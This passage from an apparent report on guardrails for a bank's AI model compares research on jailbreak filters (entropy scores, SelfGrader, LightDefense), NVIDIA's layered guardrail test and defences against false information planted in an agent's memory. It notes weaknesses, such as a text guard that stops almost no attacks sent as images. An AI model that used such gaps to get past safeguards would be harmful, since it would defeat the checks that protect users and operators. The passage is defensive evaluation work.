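Over six pairings of harmful and harmless prompts, this score had an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen3 and 0.759 on Gemma. On Gemma, harmful prompts tended to raise the entropy instead of lowering it, so a developer needs labelled examples to find out which way the entropy moves on each model.

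When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the average AUROC fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. This is worse than guessing, so the score usually rated the harmless prompts as more dangerous. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that it detects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. The harmful prompts also came from collections of mostly plain requests, while a jailbreak filter has to catch disguised ones. The researchers haven't yet compared the score with simple measures such as prompt length, and call it a diagnostic rather than a finished detector.

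*SelfGrader* has better results as a filter, although it measures something different. It asks a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is from 0 to 100, then reads the probabilities of the possible grades instead of accepting only the one the model would output. If the model gives 80 a probability of 0.6 and 60 a probability of 0.4, the maliciousness score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60, or 72. A separate request produces a harmlessness score in the same way. The final score is

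½ × maliciousness + ½ × (100 − harmlessness)

and the filter blocks anything above 50. Suppose a history student's question about bombs scores 60 for maliciousness and 90 for harmlessness. The final score is 30 + 5, or 35, so the question passes, although the maliciousness score alone would have blocked it.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, an average of 2.51% of attacks got past SelfGrader, and 0.11% also produced a harmful answer. The second figure is low in large part because the generator gave harmful answers to only about 10% of the attacks even without a filter. SelfGrader flagged 1.91% of harmless prompts, but 29.26% when the harmlessness score was removed. Without example prompts and grades in its instructions, 70% of attacks got through.

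SelfGrader uses the same token probabilities as many uncertainty scores, but it prompts the model about harm, which makes it a guard model with a graded output. Its success is therefore no reason to expect a bank's existing uncertainty score to stop jailbreaks.

In *LightDefense*, Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025) treat low uncertainty, rather than high, as a warning sign. They vary the prompt, compare the resulting outputs and take strong agreement to mean low uncertainty. Across prompts of varying harmfulness, they found a correlation of −0.86 between uncertainty and harm. They suggest that harmful requests often use specific, unambiguous language. But they measured harm with Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, so the correlation may be weaker for polite jailbreaks.

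When its uncertainty score is 0.6 or lower, LightDefense makes tokens typical of refusals more likely at the start of the answer, rather than blocking the prompt. The strength of this adjustment is 0 above the threshold, 4 at the threshold and 7.3 when uncertainty is 0, so most of the change happens at the threshold.

On a set of unsafe prompts, LightDefense cut Vicuna-7B's rate of harmful answers from 92% to 4%. The model still answered 96.2% of safe prompts, compared with 97.8% without the defence. When Yang and colleagues applied the same defence strength to every prompt, the model answered only 62.2% of the safe ones, so the uncertainty signal helps preserve usefulness. They report that each token took only 1% longer to generate, but that figure may exclude the extra outputs needed to calculate uncertainty.

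A toolkit that combined this method with an ordinary uncertainty filter would need two separate scores or a carefully chosen middle range. If one rule treated answers scoring 0.6 or below as dangerous and the other withheld those above 0.6 as unreliable, every answer would trigger one of them. The bank assistant's most dependable answers, which are the same every time, could also trigger the defence. Yang and colleagues' tests of general helpfulness suggest that this does little damage (Vicuna's score fell from 6.70 to 6.68 out of 10), but those tests don't focus on short factual questions like the bank's.

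### Tests of combined checks

The lack of a test that combines all four checks partly reflects how researchers divide the field. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* describes hallucination and jailbreaks as parallel lines of research. Hallucination studies usually use questions with known answers, and jailbreak studies use attacks, so neither measures how often a jailbreak filter blocks a correct answer that the uncertainty and hallucination checks would have passed.

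NVIDIA's test comes closest to running the full set of checks together. It uses a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents, and 215 interactions written or collected for the test. A language model judged whether each response followed the company's policies, and NVIDIA recommends checking a sample by hand.

| Set-up | Average response time | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
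| Instructions and company documents only | 0.91 s | 75.0% |
| Content safety added | 1.29 s | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak detection added | 1.36 s | 89.1% |
| Topic control added | 1.44 s | 98.9% |

Undetected violations fell from 25% to about 1%, but NVIDIA was testing its own product on a small set designed around the policies that the checks enforce. It gives no false-alarm rate, so the figures don't show how many harmless questions the complete stack would have refused. The stack also had no groundedness check or uncertainty score, although the chatbot answered from documents.

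The gain measured for each check depends on the order in which the checks were added. Topic control has the largest gain, 9.8 points, even though it was added last. Many jailbreaks ask for something unrelated to the company, so a topic check added first might have caught them and left fewer for the jailbreak detector. A bank could measure how much each check contributes to the complete stack by removing one at a time and counting the additional violations that get through.

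Some of the protection comes from the generator itself, as NVIDIA's figure of 75% without any checks shows. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separates refusals by the guard from those by the generator. One text guard stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded against the model Pixtral-12B when the attacks were sent as text, but almost none when they were sent as images. The guard accounted for none of the system's refusals in the image test, so a developer who counted only total refusals could have credited the guard with refusals the generator made.

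Counting refusals doesn't capture all the harm to ordinary users either. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) separates the risk that remains after filtering from two other problems: filters can make answers less informative or less correct, and they can cause false alarms and delay. For example, if the bank's toolkit replaces a correct fee with an outdated one, the customer gets a quick reply with the wrong fee, and a test that counts only blocked messages would miss the error.

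Combining checks can also break one of them. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences against false information planted in an AI agent's memory, first separately and then together. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, one lost access to the memory and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs. They warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. Before launch, a bank can test for this by sending the complete system a separate message for each check to flag and confirming in the log that the right check fired.
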